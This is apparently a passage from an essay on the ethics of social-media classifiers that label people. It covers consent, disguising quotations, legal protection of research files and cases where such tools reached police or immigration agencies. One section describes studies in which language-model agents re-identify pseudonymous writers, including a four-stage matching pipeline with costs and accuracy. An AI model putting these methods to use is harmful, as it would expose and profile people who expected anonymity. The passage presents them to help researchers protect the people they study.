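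An opt-out also removes a person only from the dataset. Removing one of 3,265 accounts hardly changes the gang classifier, and the police could still run it on the person who opted out.

Donated data comes closer to real consent. Users read what the study is for, then give researchers a copy of their posts or access to them. The researchers can explain the label they plan to predict, and the donor can ask questions or refuse. The method suits health research, where people may want to help others with the same condition. It would probably produce a small and unrepresentative sample of gang members or extremists. Donated data may also contain messages from friends who have not consented.

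Even if every donor gave full consent, that consent would not cover the people classified later. Mühlhoff argues that volunteers therefore decide for everyone else. An employer could take a classifier trained on tweets donated to autism research and run it on any applicant with a public account.

Community involvement at least brings in people who resemble those studied without their knowledge. Desmond Patton, who criticised the 2016 gang classifier, worked with colleagues on a different system, meant to detect aggression and loss in tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago so that somebody could step in before violence occurred. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* describes how the team hired formerly gang-involved young people as experts to explain local language, people and events. They could tell the researchers when an apparent threat was a song lyric, or when a seemingly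 harmless phrase referred to a killing. Better labels should reduce mistakes, both for people in the study and for those classified later.

These young people were experts, but advising on what a tweet means is different from deciding whether anyone should build the system. They also could not speak for everyone it might affect. A former gang member may want more or less police intervention than a current member does, and neither can consent for a neighbour who was never in a gang. Jaiswal and colleagues go further, asking for collaboration from the start or for autistic people to lead the work, and recommending surveys of whether the community wants such tools. This is a stronger safeguard than advice because the community could reject the tool. But approval would reflect only the majority or the people who took part, and an autistic person who disagreed would be just as exposed to the finished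 classifier.

Consent has to come from the person being classified, and only whoever runs the classifier is in a position to ask for it beforehand. A clinic could ask a patient before screening their posts for signs of autism, but a police force looking for unknown gang members would be unlikely to ask, because asking would warn them.

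## Withholding names, handles and quotations

Researchers who study people without asking them usually try to keep readers from identifying those people. An ethics board may require this, as Wright State's did in the gang study. Researchers leave out profile details that would lead a reader to an account, since each detail gives a different way to find it.

| Withheld | What a reader can no longer do | What may still lead to the account |
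|---|---|---|
| Handle | Open the account directly | A quoted post |
| Real name | Look the person up elsewhere | An employer, school or job title |
| Pictures | Recognise a face or run an image search | A detailed description of the picture |
| Exact words | Paste a sentence into a search engine | Unusual words, or the story the post tells |
| Location and dates | Narrow a search to one town, forum or year | An event that the post mentions |
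| Network | Match a person's contacts with those on another site | A named friend or follower |
| List of accounts | Download the dataset again, account by account | Instructions for collecting the same accounts |

Removing one detail does little to hide someone's identity if the others remain. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, recalls a dataset of Harvard students' Facebook profiles that its makers had tried to anonymise. Once the university and year group were known, anyone who was the only student from a particular country could be identified. People can also be identified by their contacts. Narayanan and Shmatikov took a map of Twitter users' connections, without names, and re-identified a third of the people in it who also had accounts on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, with an error rate of 12%.

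### Searching for a quoted sentence

A sentence of more than ten words is often unique, so a reader who searches for it in quotation marks may find only the original post. The post shows the handle, which leads to everything else the person has posted publicly. If a paper quoted the sentence as an example of how gang members write, the reader also learns that university researchers classified the account as a gang member's.

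Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *Don't quote me*, tested whether tweets quoted in published research could be traced to the people who wrote them. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for articles from 2015 and 2016 that analysed Twitter content, and reviewed the 112 on population health that they could open. Of these, 81 (72%) quoted at least one tweet, and the team traced at least one quoted tweet to its author in 68 of those 81 (84%). Usernames appeared in 23 of the 112 articles (21%), and only one article reported consent to reveal anyone's identity.

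The 84% is the share of articles in which the team traced at least one quoted tweet to its author. An article with ten quotations counted even if the team traced only one, so the share of individual tweets traced may well be lower.

Twitter's rules allowed researchers to quote posts, but Ayers and colleagues point to a stricter standard from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which permits identifying information only if it is scientifically essential and the person has given written consent. They argue that quoting tweets was never essential, because all the studies drew conclusions about populations. The argument is weaker for a paper about a classifier, because a few example posts may be the only way for readers to judge what "gang member" or "depressed" meant in practice.

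Researchers now seem to leave out handles more often than quotations. *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data*, a 2024 review of 108 health studies, found usernames or pseudonyms in only 4 of them, while 76 quoted posts. Of those 76, 52 used only verbatim quotations, and 17 of the 52 described steps to de-identify the users, such as removing names.

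People can also delete a post after a researcher has copied it. Ford and colleagues suggest checking before publication that every quoted post is still online and dropping any that is not, since deletion may mean that the author no longer wants others to use it. This check misses posts deleted after publication. Deletion also does not reliably remove a post from the internet. Reagle used outside archives of Reddit to trace quotations in four papers to posts that their authors had since deleted.

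### Rewording, translating and combining

Researchers can disguise a post to keep its character without using its exact words. Reagle uses Bruckman's scale of disguise. Light disguise removes usernames but may keep verbatim quotations. Heavy disguise avoids any quotation that a search could trace and adds some false details. Moderate disguise mixes the two.

Reagle tested whether disguise works by searching for the sources used in 22 papers about Reddit, using Google, Reddit's own search and RedditSearch, a third-party index. Reagle found at least one source for each of the 3 papers that quoted verbatim and for 11 of the 19 whose researchers said they had reworded quotations. In total, Reagle found 38 of 41 sources from the verbatim papers and at least 53 of about 135 from the reworded ones. Rewording therefore helped a good deal on average, but its success varied widely from paper to paper.

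Many of the disguises failed because the wording had barely changed. One team had added a single adjective to a twenty-word phrase, and another had changed little except the punctuation. Others kept rare words that could be found with a search engine. One researcher had reworded the posts well enough that none of the three search tools could find them, but had printed the titles of the discussions they came from. Once Reagle had found the discussion, he could easily match the posts. Some teams had made mistakes, such as putting verbatim quotations back in while revising the paper.

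Disguised posts were harder to trace when they came from a dozen or more forums, because there was far more text to search. Testing the disguises also helped. One researcher kept replacing words and searching for the result until nothing turned up. But another tested only with unrestricted Google searches, and Reagle found 12 of that paper's 17 sources, partly by limiting Google searches to Reddit.

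Naming the forum can be hard to avoid. *Can't believe I'm crying over an anime girl* (2025), a study of how fans grieve when a virtual streamer retires, reworded quotations and left out usernames but named the Reddit forums because it compared them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) did not compare forums in its examples, so it could paraphrase every post and omit usernames, links and forum names.

Translation changes every word of a post, and researchers who publish in a different language from the post have to translate it anyway. Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Making Sense of Audience Change*, analysed 262 comments from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, about an apparent influx of male users during the World Cup. They translated the quotations into English, reworded them lightly, kept no usernames and did not plan to release the original comments. Their university's rules did not require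 formal ethics review.

A search for the English translation should not find the original comment, but Zhou and Zhou also name the platform, say when they began collecting, and list the subject of each of the eight discussions and how many comments they took from it. By Reagle's reasoning, these details leave only a small amount of material to search. A determined reader could look for the eight discussions, translate the quotations back into Chinese and compare them with the comments. That risk may be acceptable for comments about a platform's audience, but it would be harder to accept for comments that a researcher had labelled as signs of extremism.

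A composite quotation goes further by combining several people's remarks into one that nobody wrote. No single post matches it, but a search can still find an original if the composite copies a distinctive phrase from it. Markham, an internet researcher, has defended such careful invention as "ethical fabrication". Aggregation removes the quotations and reports only figures for whole groups, such as the share of curse words across all the gang accounts. It is the safest of these methods if the groups are large enough that no figure describes one recognisable person.

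### What language models change

Rewording a quotation until a search engine cannot find it may not hide who wrote it, because language models can match facts, opinions and writing habits as well as words. The models also cost so little to run that someone could use them to identify people who would never have been worth a human investigator's time.

One step is to infer traits from posts that do not state them. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a system in which four model-driven agents collect and refine guesses about the person behind a pseudonymous account. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues give the system's accuracy as 85–92% in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). The clues can be spread over many ordinary posts. The profiler in *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) infers age, income and occupation and cites the posts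 behind each guess. Removing the cited posts reduced its success much more than removing the same number at random, so a researcher could use such a tool to decide which posts to leave out.

Lermen and colleagues went further and put names to accounts. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to a language-model agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

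For larger searches, the team split the work into four stages:

1. A model extracts identifying details from a person's posts, such as jobs, cities and interests.
2. A search compares numerical summaries of these details and returns the most similar candidates.
3. A model reads the top candidates and picks the likeliest match, or none.
4. A confidence score decides which matches to report and which to discard.

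In a test with 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News users, this method found 45.1% of the matching accounts, and 99% of the matches it made were correct. An older statistical method found 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. Even so, the gap between the two methods shows that language models have made it much easier for an outsider to identify people from ordinary text.

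Research data have also proved vulnerable to re-identification. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI in their work, with some details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) traced 6 of the 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work to particular publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were theses, which have one author. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But Li notes that participants could reasonably have thought they would stay anonymous, since an interview script included a promise that their words would not be "personally attributed" to them.

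By late 2026 some models could name an author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single piece of writing, with no web access and no list of candidates. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of those by writers who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Across the study's public texts, 87% of the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were right, so someone could discard the less confident answers and rely on the rest.

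The risk of identification varies, probably with how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 79% of comments in a programming forum but only 13% in an anthropology forum. A related model named none of the accounts that had no earlier activity in the forum.

Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing a text with an AI model only partly protects its author from being identified, because the content still points to them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports that several rewriting tools had a negligible effect on attempts to match anonymous chatbot conversations to their authors.

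Removing names is not enough to prevent identification either. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews based on real people's public information. They then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews whose subjects models had identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, halving average accuracy, which gives some support to the old practice of inventing details. But some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

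These experiments used whole comments, interviews or long histories. One reworded tweet gives a model much less text, so the figures probably overstate the danger of publishing one. They are a better guide to what could happen if researchers released thousands of a user's tweets with only the handle removed, for example in a dataset for training classifiers.

Tracing an account can also reveal more about its owner than it used to. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents use public online sources to answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers. The agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost, and occasionally found home addresses, hidden relatives and evidence of affairs. A researcher who prints a pseudonym because it is not a real name may now be giving readers enough to start such an investigation.

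The older advice is still worth following, because many curious readers will try only a search engine. If the label is sensitive, researchers should also test whether a model can name the author, preferably using one on their own computer so that they don't send the posts to another company. If the model succeeds, they can ask the author for permission to quote, or report only totals. Hiding a person often makes the example less useful. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tries to manage this by having a model preserve the main topic of an interview in detail and make the surrounding facts vaguer.

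Models may also affect whether a study needs ethics review under the Common Rule. If someone can spend a few dollars on a model to identify who wrote a text, a review board has reason to treat the text as identifiable even without handles.

### When the authorities want the researcher's files

Even if a paper omits every name, the researcher may keep a file that lists them. In the gang study, the file most useful to the police would have been the list of labelled accounts. The police can read public tweets, but they do not have the researchers' labels and may not have tweets that users have since deleted. They can try to obtain such files with a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. American law gives researchers no general equivalent of lawyer-client privilege, so a promise of confidentiality may not be enough to resist a subpoena.

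Boston College's Belfast Project is the best-known example. From 2001 to 2006, its interviewers recorded former members of republican and loyalist paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland and promised to keep the tapes confidential until the speakers died. The project director's contract with the college limited this guarantee to what American law allowed, but the agreements the interviewees signed did not mention the limit.

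In 2011 the US Justice Department subpoenaed interview tapes from Boston College on behalf of the British authorities, who were investigating the 1972 abduction and murder of Jean McConville. A federal judge ordered the college to hand over 85 interviews. In 2013 an appeals court reduced the number to 11 because the others were not relevant to the investigation, but the promise of confidentiality did not protect those 11. Prosecutors later used recordings in a case against Ivor Bell, a veteran republican. A Belfast judge excluded them as unreliable in 2019, and the jury acquitted Bell on the judge's direction.

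Unlike the interviewees, who could have refused to speak, people whose public posts end up in a classifier's training data have no choice about being included. They may not know that a file exists that could be subpoenaed.

A Certificate of Confidentiality gives American researchers a much stronger defence. Under section 301(d) of the Public Health Service Act, a researcher who holds one must not reveal identifiable, sensitive information about research subjects in any federal, state or local proceeding without the subject's consent. The information is also permanently "immune from the legal process". Since October 2017 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has automatically issued certificates for NIH-funded research that collects or uses such information. Researchers with other funding can apply for one.

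In 1973 New York's highest court upheld an earlier, similar protection. It let the director of a methadone programme refuse to give the police photographs of patients, after a witness to a killing thought she had seen the killer at the clinic. Certificates have exceptions, however. Outside legal proceedings, researchers may still have to make reports that other laws require, for example about child abuse or infectious disease. They may share the data for other research that follows the federal rules. A foreign court need not recognise the certificate.

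The statute covers information about a person, gathered or used in research, that identifies them or carries "at least a very small risk" of doing so in combination with other sources. It does not exclude information that was once public, so a file of public tweets with handles seems to fit, as does a label that the researchers created. Although the statute uses the word "sensitive", its definition depends on whether the information could identify someone, not on how intimate it is. Under the National Institutes of Health's policy, even an exempt study can qualify if its records identify people.

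This interpretation is based on the statute's text, and a court could take a narrower view of public posts. Even on the broad reading, a certificate protects only the researcher's copy and the label. The police can still read the same posts on the platform or seek deleted ones from the company.

Research funded by certain Justice Department grants has a separate protection under 34 USC 10231 and its regulation, 28 CFR part 22. Grant applicants who plan to collect identifiable information must submit a privacy certificate (distinct from a Certificate of Confidentiality) that commits them to safeguards. They may use the information only for research or statistics. The information is immune from legal process, and courts cannot admit it as evidence without the consent of the person who supplied it. Violators can be fined up to $10,000.

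This protection has gaps that matter for social media. The regulation excludes records that a statute designates as public, and anything taken from them. That exclusion probably does not apply to tweets, which are public because users made them so. But the statute protects information that somebody "furnished", and users who never heard of a study did not knowingly furnish anything to it. The regulation's definition is broader and includes information obtained from anyone who holds it. Another exclusion, for information about future criminal conduct, might cover a tweet that threatens a shooting.

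If these rules covered the justice grant that funded the gang study, the researchers could not have given the police their list of flagged accounts for use in investigations. A rule about identifiable information would not have stopped them from handing over the classifier, though, because the classifier identifies nobody until someone runs it on an account.

### Verification and the limits of withholding

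Secrecy makes research harder to check. Outsiders cannot reread the 400 accounts labelled "gang" to decide whether they agree. A composite quotation is even harder to verify because there is no original. One researcher whom Reagle interviewed had shown invented quotations and images to a group of sociologists, who were upset to learn that the material was not authentic. Reagle's own paper is also harder to check because it does not name the 22 papers tested, to spare their authors embarrassment. Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and data because they judged that the harm of releasing them would outweigh the benefit of strict reproducibility.

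Researchers who withhold names, handles and quotations can still let others check some of their work without exposing anyone. They can publish their labelling instructions, report how often two people independently chose the same label, and let an outside expert inspect the accounts under restricted access. These checks matter most to people classified later, because a classifier trained on wrong labels will repeat the mistakes on them.

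| Group | How someone could attach the label to a person | What withholding profile details does |
|---|---|---|
| Studied users | Trace an example in the paper to an account | Makes this harder |
| People classified later | Run the classifier on an account they have already found | Nothing |

A studied user can fall into both rows, because the police could also run the finished classifier on an account from the study.

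## How research classifiers reach the police

A police force might get a research classifier because an agency paid a university to build it, researchers developed it with police partners, or a company turned a published method or dataset into a product. A health or safety classifier can also lead to officers visiting someone, even if the police don't run it. The evidence for these routes is uneven, and the best-documented case is one in which an agency paid a university to build the classifier.

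### Project Night Fury

In September 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hired the University of Alabama at Birmingham to build tools for finding supporters of terrorism on social media. The university had proposed the work in response to a standing invitation to researchers. The department's inspector general later called the project Night Fury. When the Brennan Center (2022), a law and policy institute in New York, requested records, the contract did not appear to be public. DHS (2023) later released a redacted copy.

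On Facebook, the university was to automate the search for "potential pro-terrorist" accounts and the open groups where they interacted. It would rank the accounts by a "Risk Score" based on attributes it had developed with DHS. On Twitter, it would start from confirmed pro-terrorist accounts and decide which linked accounts deserved the same label. The Wright State researchers had tried something similar, and most of the candidates they found were wrong.

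Other tasks were to detect bots, trace links between forums and social media, and follow smaller platforms such as Telegram and VK. The university also had to use people's keywords and hashtags to estimate their location, and add it to the risk score.

The university's contract defined terrorist groups as those that a government agency had identified, but it did not define "pro-terrorist". Its schedule of deliverables used "pro-Jihad" to describe the Twitter accounts instead. In Vice's *‘Night Fury’*, Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center said the project would probably have included a disproportionate number of Muslims, and could have affected academics, activists and journalists who discuss terrorist groups or American foreign policy. These people may well share the same videos and news as a supporter of terrorism.

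DHS planned up to three years of work:

- In the first year, the university would build the tools and deliver lists of accounts.
- In the second, if DHS chose to continue, it would test them in "an operational environment" at a site run by DHS or a partner, train the staff there and write a user guide.
- In the third, it would test the methods in other fields, such as human trafficking, and prepare the tools for sale or for transfer to DHS. People who could not write code had to be able to use them.

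Undergraduates could be among the university staff who supported DHS on site.

The university was to send the government accounts and posts every week while the research was still going on. DHS also had the right to use all the data, including posts collected from social media, for research "or mission operations". Unlike readers of the gang study, DHS would receive the accounts and could act on a label.

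DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis (PTA)*, a form that helps its privacy office decide whether a project needs closer examination, gives a more cautious account. The three surviving versions describe the work as staying in the university's and the department's laboratories until the methods were mature enough for operational testing. According to one version, Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Transportation Security Administration and the citizenship service would advise the researchers. That version also lists handles, email addresses, pictures and phone numbers among the information the project might collect. The spaces for the privacy office's decision are blank in all three.

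Neither the contract nor the privacy forms record a decision by an ethics board. A review may still have taken place, since a university can keep its board's decisions in its own files. A board could also have decided that collecting public posts was not human subjects research. The Common Rule's exclusion for homeland security operations would have been harder to rely on, because DHS described the work as research and development.

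A board reviewing the project would have had good reason to ask about the weekly lists, because sending subjects' accounts to a security agency was part of the research itself. Any resulting investigation would therefore be hard to dismiss as a long-range effect.

### The complaint and the audit

In March 2020 someone complained to the department's inspector general about possible privacy violations in Night Fury. The complaint alleged that the project had collected millions of social media records, including posts, videos and photographs, and that the department might not have supervised it properly. The project cost $443,000, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *S&T Needs to Improve Its Management and Oversight of R&D Projects* (2022).

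The inspector general found that Night Fury had a completed checklist for sensitive information and a privacy threshold analysis, which the department's privacy office was still reviewing. The form had already led privacy staff in the research directorate to start preparing further documents. While doing so, they became concerned about the project and alerted the department's privacy office.

The audit's main criticisms concern projects other than Night Fury. After looking into Night Fury, the inspector general examined 24 of the directorate's 369 research projects. Managers had not prepared a privacy threshold analysis for 13 of them, although 9 of those 13 involved personal information. Officials had classed 12 of the 24 as high-risk, and the contracts for 6 of those 12 lacked at least one of the required clauses on protecting sensitive information. The directorate accepted all five recommendations.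 The audit was about compliance with departmental rules, so none of the recommendations concerned the accuracy of risk scores or what might happen to people who received a high one.

DHS told Vice that it had stopped work on Night Fury in October 2019 and ended the contract that December. The complaint therefore cannot have ended the project, and the privacy office was still reviewing the form after the contract ended. The published statement gives no reason for stopping. Work stopped near the end of the contract's first year, so the university probably never reached the operational tests planned for the second. The cost also suggests an early end, since Vice found a potential value of $3.4 million in procurement records.

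The released documents are good evidence that DHS ordered a classifier of people and that a university agreed to build it. They do not show which lists DHS received, whether any officer acted on them, or whether anyone was questioned, refused a visa or arrested because of the classifier.

### Researchers who work with the police

Cardiff University's HateLab developed its tools in partnership with the British police. Its founder, Matthew Williams, and his colleague Pete Burnap trained an early classifier of hate speech on tweets posted after the 2013 murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in London, and presented it as an aid to policy and decision making. They also worked on the larger British survey of Twitter users' views on consent.

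HateLab later built such classifiers into a dashboard developed with the National Online Hate Crime Hub, a police unit the British government set up in 2017. The dashboard shows how the amount of hate speech varies over time and by place. Police could use it to see whether hatred of a particular group is rising after a terrorist attack or a vote, and to warn or reassure the people at risk.

In a 2020 article in the *British Journal of Criminology*, Williams, Burnap and colleagues compared tweets with police records for London over eight months. Areas with more anti-Black and anti-Muslim tweets tended to have more racially and religiously aggravated crime, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between areas. This does not prove that the tweets caused the crimes, but such tweets could still be a useful warning sign.

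HateLab's approach is much safer for individuals than Night Fury's. Its classifiers label posts, and its dashboard adds up the labels. If the software misreads a joke as hatred, a total is off by one, but nobody becomes a suspect. This protection depends on the dashboard, because the classifiers still label each post individually. An officer with access to the underlying posts could use the same labels to list the people who wrote them.

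The totals can also mislead the police. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used American datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. Police using a dashboard with a similar bias could send extra officers to a neighbourhood because of its residents' dialect. The study did not cover HateLab's classifiers, but anyone who supplies such a tool to the police should test it for this bias.

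### Companies that reuse published research

University research on crime has reached the police through companies. PredPol, an American firm, sold forecasts of where crimes would occur, using methods its founders had developed and published as academics. Marinus Analytics grew out of Carnegie Mellon University and sells Traffic Jam, which detectives use to find victims of trafficking by searching online sex advertisements for signs of it.

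Neither product closely resembles the gang classifier, because PredPol made forecasts about places and Traffic Jam mainly analyzes advertisements. The researchers also commercialized both products themselves, so they knew who the customers would be. A researcher who publishes a classifier may worry more that a stranger will use it.

In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, for academic use. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that its users had included SenseTime and Megvii, two Chinese companies that supplied surveillance technology to the police. Microsoft withdrew the dataset that year, but copies remained in circulation.

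There is little evidence that companies have built police products from research classifiers that label social media accounts. There is no public record of a company doing so with the Wright State gang classifier, for example. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because a company can follow the instructions in a paper without asking the researchers and has little reason to tell competitors where its method came from. Police contracts also often describe what a product does without explaining how it was made.

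Companies can also do without research classifiers, as Dataminr seems to have done. This American firm finds breaking news in social media posts and sends alerts to clients, including the police. In October 2020 the journalist Sam Biddle reported, citing company documents and people familiar with its work, that Dataminr's staff had searched Twitter for signs of gang activity and kept lists of accounts they associated with gangs. The staff relied heavily on their own judgement, which Biddle's sources said led them to concentrate on Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Dataminr denied that its alerts were related to users' race or ethnicity.

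If Biddle's sources are right, Dataminr's staff were labelling people much as the Wright State researchers had. The staff had no published error rate, and no ethics board asked them to withhold names. Dataminr's customers would still have received alerts about supposed gang activity without the gang paper, but a classifier could make such work cheaper and extend it to far more accounts.

### Health alerts that bring the police

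A classifier meant to help people can also lead to a visit from the police. In 2017 Facebook began using software to search posts and live videos for signs that a user might be suicidal. The company had trained it partly on posts reported by concerned friends. Staff reviewed the flagged posts and videos and contacted local emergency services if they thought someone was in immediate danger. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the previous year.

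Some of these people are probably alive because of the alerts. But Facebook did not publish how many of the 3,500 had been in danger, or what happened to them afterwards. The New York Times described a case in Ohio where a woman told the officer who found her that she was not thinking of suicide. He insisted that she go to hospital for an assessment, and said he would take her there if she refused. The officer may have been right to be careful, since people in danger sometimes deny it. If he was wrong, the woman lost her freedom for a time because a classifier and a reviewer had flagged her post.

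A police visit can also be dangerous. The Washington Post's database of fatal shootings by American police records signs of mental illness in roughly a fifth of the people killed. Most of those encounters had nothing to do with social media, and the figure does not measure how often welfare checks end badly. But it suggests that a false alarm can cause worse harm than embarrassment, and that researchers who propose to detect suicide risk should ask who will respond to the alert.

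Ian Barnett and John Torous argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019 that Facebook's programme resembled medical research and should meet similar ethical standards. A university team testing the same idea on patients would usually have to explain to an ethics board how it would handle false alarms. Facebook used its own platform and money, so the Common Rule did not require it to get a board's permission.

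Academic researchers had been predicting depression and suicide risk from posts for years before Facebook introduced its tool. Their papers may have encouraged the company, but it had its own engineers and far better data than any university. The programme shows how a health label can reach the police, but it gives little evidence of whether a published classifier was needed for that.

### Immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026

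American immigration authorities now want to monitor social media on a much larger scale than Night Fury did. On 1 December 2026 the Christian Science Monitor published an investigation of ICE's plans, conducted with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the findings. A DHS document from May 2025 authorises contractors to follow public posts in real time on platforms including Facebook, X, Instagram, Reddit and Bluesky, and to look for threats to ICE's staff, buildings and operations.

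The contractors can take screenshots, use facial recognition, locate users, search for deleted posts and create psychological profiles. They also classify posts that mention ICE as positive, neutral or negative towards the agency. They have to report daily, weekly, monthly and annually, even when there is nothing to report. According to a privacy assessment from August 2025, ICE will not notify the people whose information it collects.

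Wilkins (2026), in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*, writes that the daily reports are meant to summarise "negative references to ICE". YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that ICE hired the company Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million.

ICE has an obvious reason to look for threats, since its officers can be attacked, but criticism of a government agency is lawful. A perfectly accurate classifier for a label such as "negative towards ICE" could do more harm than a poor one, because it would give the agency a complete record of its critics.

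The investigation describes the case of Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator in New York. In June, two ICE agents approached her while she was working at a polling site. They gave her a written warning about a post that identified Jonathan Ross, the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to remove the post. She refused. DHS later alleged that she had posted Ross's home address, which she denies. She has reportedly not been charged, and has requested the evidence behind the warning. Maxwell does not say how ICE found the post, so the case shows how the agency may respond to a post but doesn't show that a classifier flagged it.

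Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* that the monitoring has led to a lawsuit under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. ICE apparently states in a document that users can opt out by not posting. But people who stop posting to avoid government attention give up the speech that the amendment protects. Levinson-Waldman made a similar point in Common Dreams (2019), citing research that people censor themselves when they know the government is watching.

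The investigation is strong evidence of demand, but it does not establish that academic papers supplied the tools. Sorting posts into positive, neutral and negative is one of the oldest tasks in computer text analysis, and commercial software has offered it for years. A contractor could also ask a language model to do it.

### The case for police use

People sometimes announce violence before they commit it. In September 2017 a YouTube user reported a comment in which someone said he was going to be "a professional school shooter". The FBI failed to identify the writer. Five months later Nikolas Cruz, who had posted the comment under his own name, killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. If the police never looked at social media, they would miss some warnings like this one.

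The case lends less support to using classifiers, because a member of the public had already found the comment and passed it on. Investigators then failed to connect it with a person. A classifier that sent the FBI thousands more alarming comments, most of them jokes or boasts, might have made such a failure more likely. A classifier would help more with threats that nobody reports, provided officers had time to check them.

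The argument for police use is strongest when the aim is to find victims. A trafficked teenager may be unable to call the police, and a detective cannot read every advertisement in the country. A wrong flag also tends to do less harm if the officer following it up is looking for someone to help. But adults who sell sex by choice may suffer if police arrive, especially where selling sex is a crime or where they could be deported.

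A tool's purpose can also change after it is built. The Night Fury contract allowed DHS to request the same techniques for human trafficking and international crime. Much of the same software could serve both purposes, but someone who approved of using it to find trafficking victims might not approve of using it to score people for their views.

### What happens when the label is wrong

A wrong label does the same harm whether a person or a program assigned it. Jelani Henry, a teenager from Harlem, was jailed on Rikers Island for about a year and a half awaiting trial for attempted murder before the case was dismissed. The Verge reported in 2014 that prosecutors had used his online connections to a local gang, including posts he had "liked" on Facebook, to argue against bail. A classifier could learn from likes on a friend's posts, although none was used in this case.

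Security agencies have also read too much into a few posts. The Intercept (2019) describes intelligence reports from the time of the protests against police violence in Ferguson and Baltimore, in which officials exaggerated isolated social media activity, mostly by foreign accounts, to suggest that the protesters were connected to the Islamic State. No evidence of a connection ever emerged.

A label can also be hard to remove once it is in a government system. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez (2023) write in *Overdue Scrutiny for Watch Listing and Risk Prediction* that vague standards bring people with no connection to terrorism into DHS's programmes, most of them Muslims, people of colour, and people of Middle Eastern or South Asian descent. They also say the records are full of factual errors. The Brennan Center, which published their report, campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance,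 but its criticism fits what happened with CalGang, California's gang database.

We cannot tell from these cases how often police mislabel people based on social media. Agencies rarely publish error rates, and the Corvallis audit is one of the few outside checks of a tool police had bought. The audit could examine only what the program had flagged, not the people it had missed.

Human review catches some errors, but reviewers may defer to the program or lack the knowledge to correct it. An officer who sees a "Risk Score" next to a profile may read an ambiguous post as a threat. A flag is also most likely to be wrong when the trait is rare, as the calculation for the gang classifier showed, and terrorism is far rarer than gang membership. The Night Fury contract required the university to measure its tools' performance, but the released text sets no maximum for false positives.

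### Did the papers make a difference?

Showing that a research classifier contributed to policing requires evidence that an agency wanted the tool, that university research supplied it, and that someone used it on real people. Most known cases lack evidence of at least one of these.

| Case | Did police or a security agency want it? | Did university research supply it? | Did anyone use it to act on individuals? |
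|---|---|---|---|
| Night Fury | Yes, DHS paid for it | Yes, under contract | Not known |
| Wright State gang classifier | Researchers proposed police use | Yes | No known police use |
| HateLab | Yes, as a partner | Yes | Designed to show totals |
| Traffic Jam | Yes | Yes, through a spin-off company | Yes, to find victims |
| Dataminr's gang monitoring | Police bought its alerts | None known | Staff kept lists of accounts |
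| Facebook's suicide alerts | Facebook approached responders | Facebook built its own | Yes, in welfare checks |
| ICE monitoring, 2025–26 | Yes | None known | One known warning, of uncertain origin |

Traffic Jam meets all three conditions, but it searches advertisements, not the accounts of ordinary social media users. Among the projects that label such accounts, Night Fury comes closest to meeting the conditions, but it is a poor example of a paper leading to police use because the agency funded the project before the classifier was built.

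The Night Fury contract contains one direct sign that agencies look to the academic literature for methods. It required the university to survey recent publications on detecting bots and judge which techniques would work on very large collections of tweets. This requirement concerns fake accounts, but a department could easily ask for a similar survey on classifiers of people. A published paper could then influence a police tool even if its authors never hear of the tool.

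However, police monitored social media before these classifiers existed, and much of the work still needs no machine learning. The Record's *Probe reveals DHS relies on fake social media accounts to investigate targets* describes border officials who set up false profiles to gather information about people. The program used in Corvallis relied on keywords. Language models have also weakened the link between research and police use, because an agency can now describe the label it wants in a sentence, without a training set or a paper to copy.

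A paper probably makes the most difference when it offers something an agency could not easily get elsewhere, such as thousands of carefully labelled accounts or local experts' explanations of slang. It may also lend authority to a label. An officer can more easily defend a list of supposed gang members if university researchers have reported that software can recognise gang members, even if the officer uses a different program with unknown error rates.

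## What researchers can restrict: data, models and the choice of label

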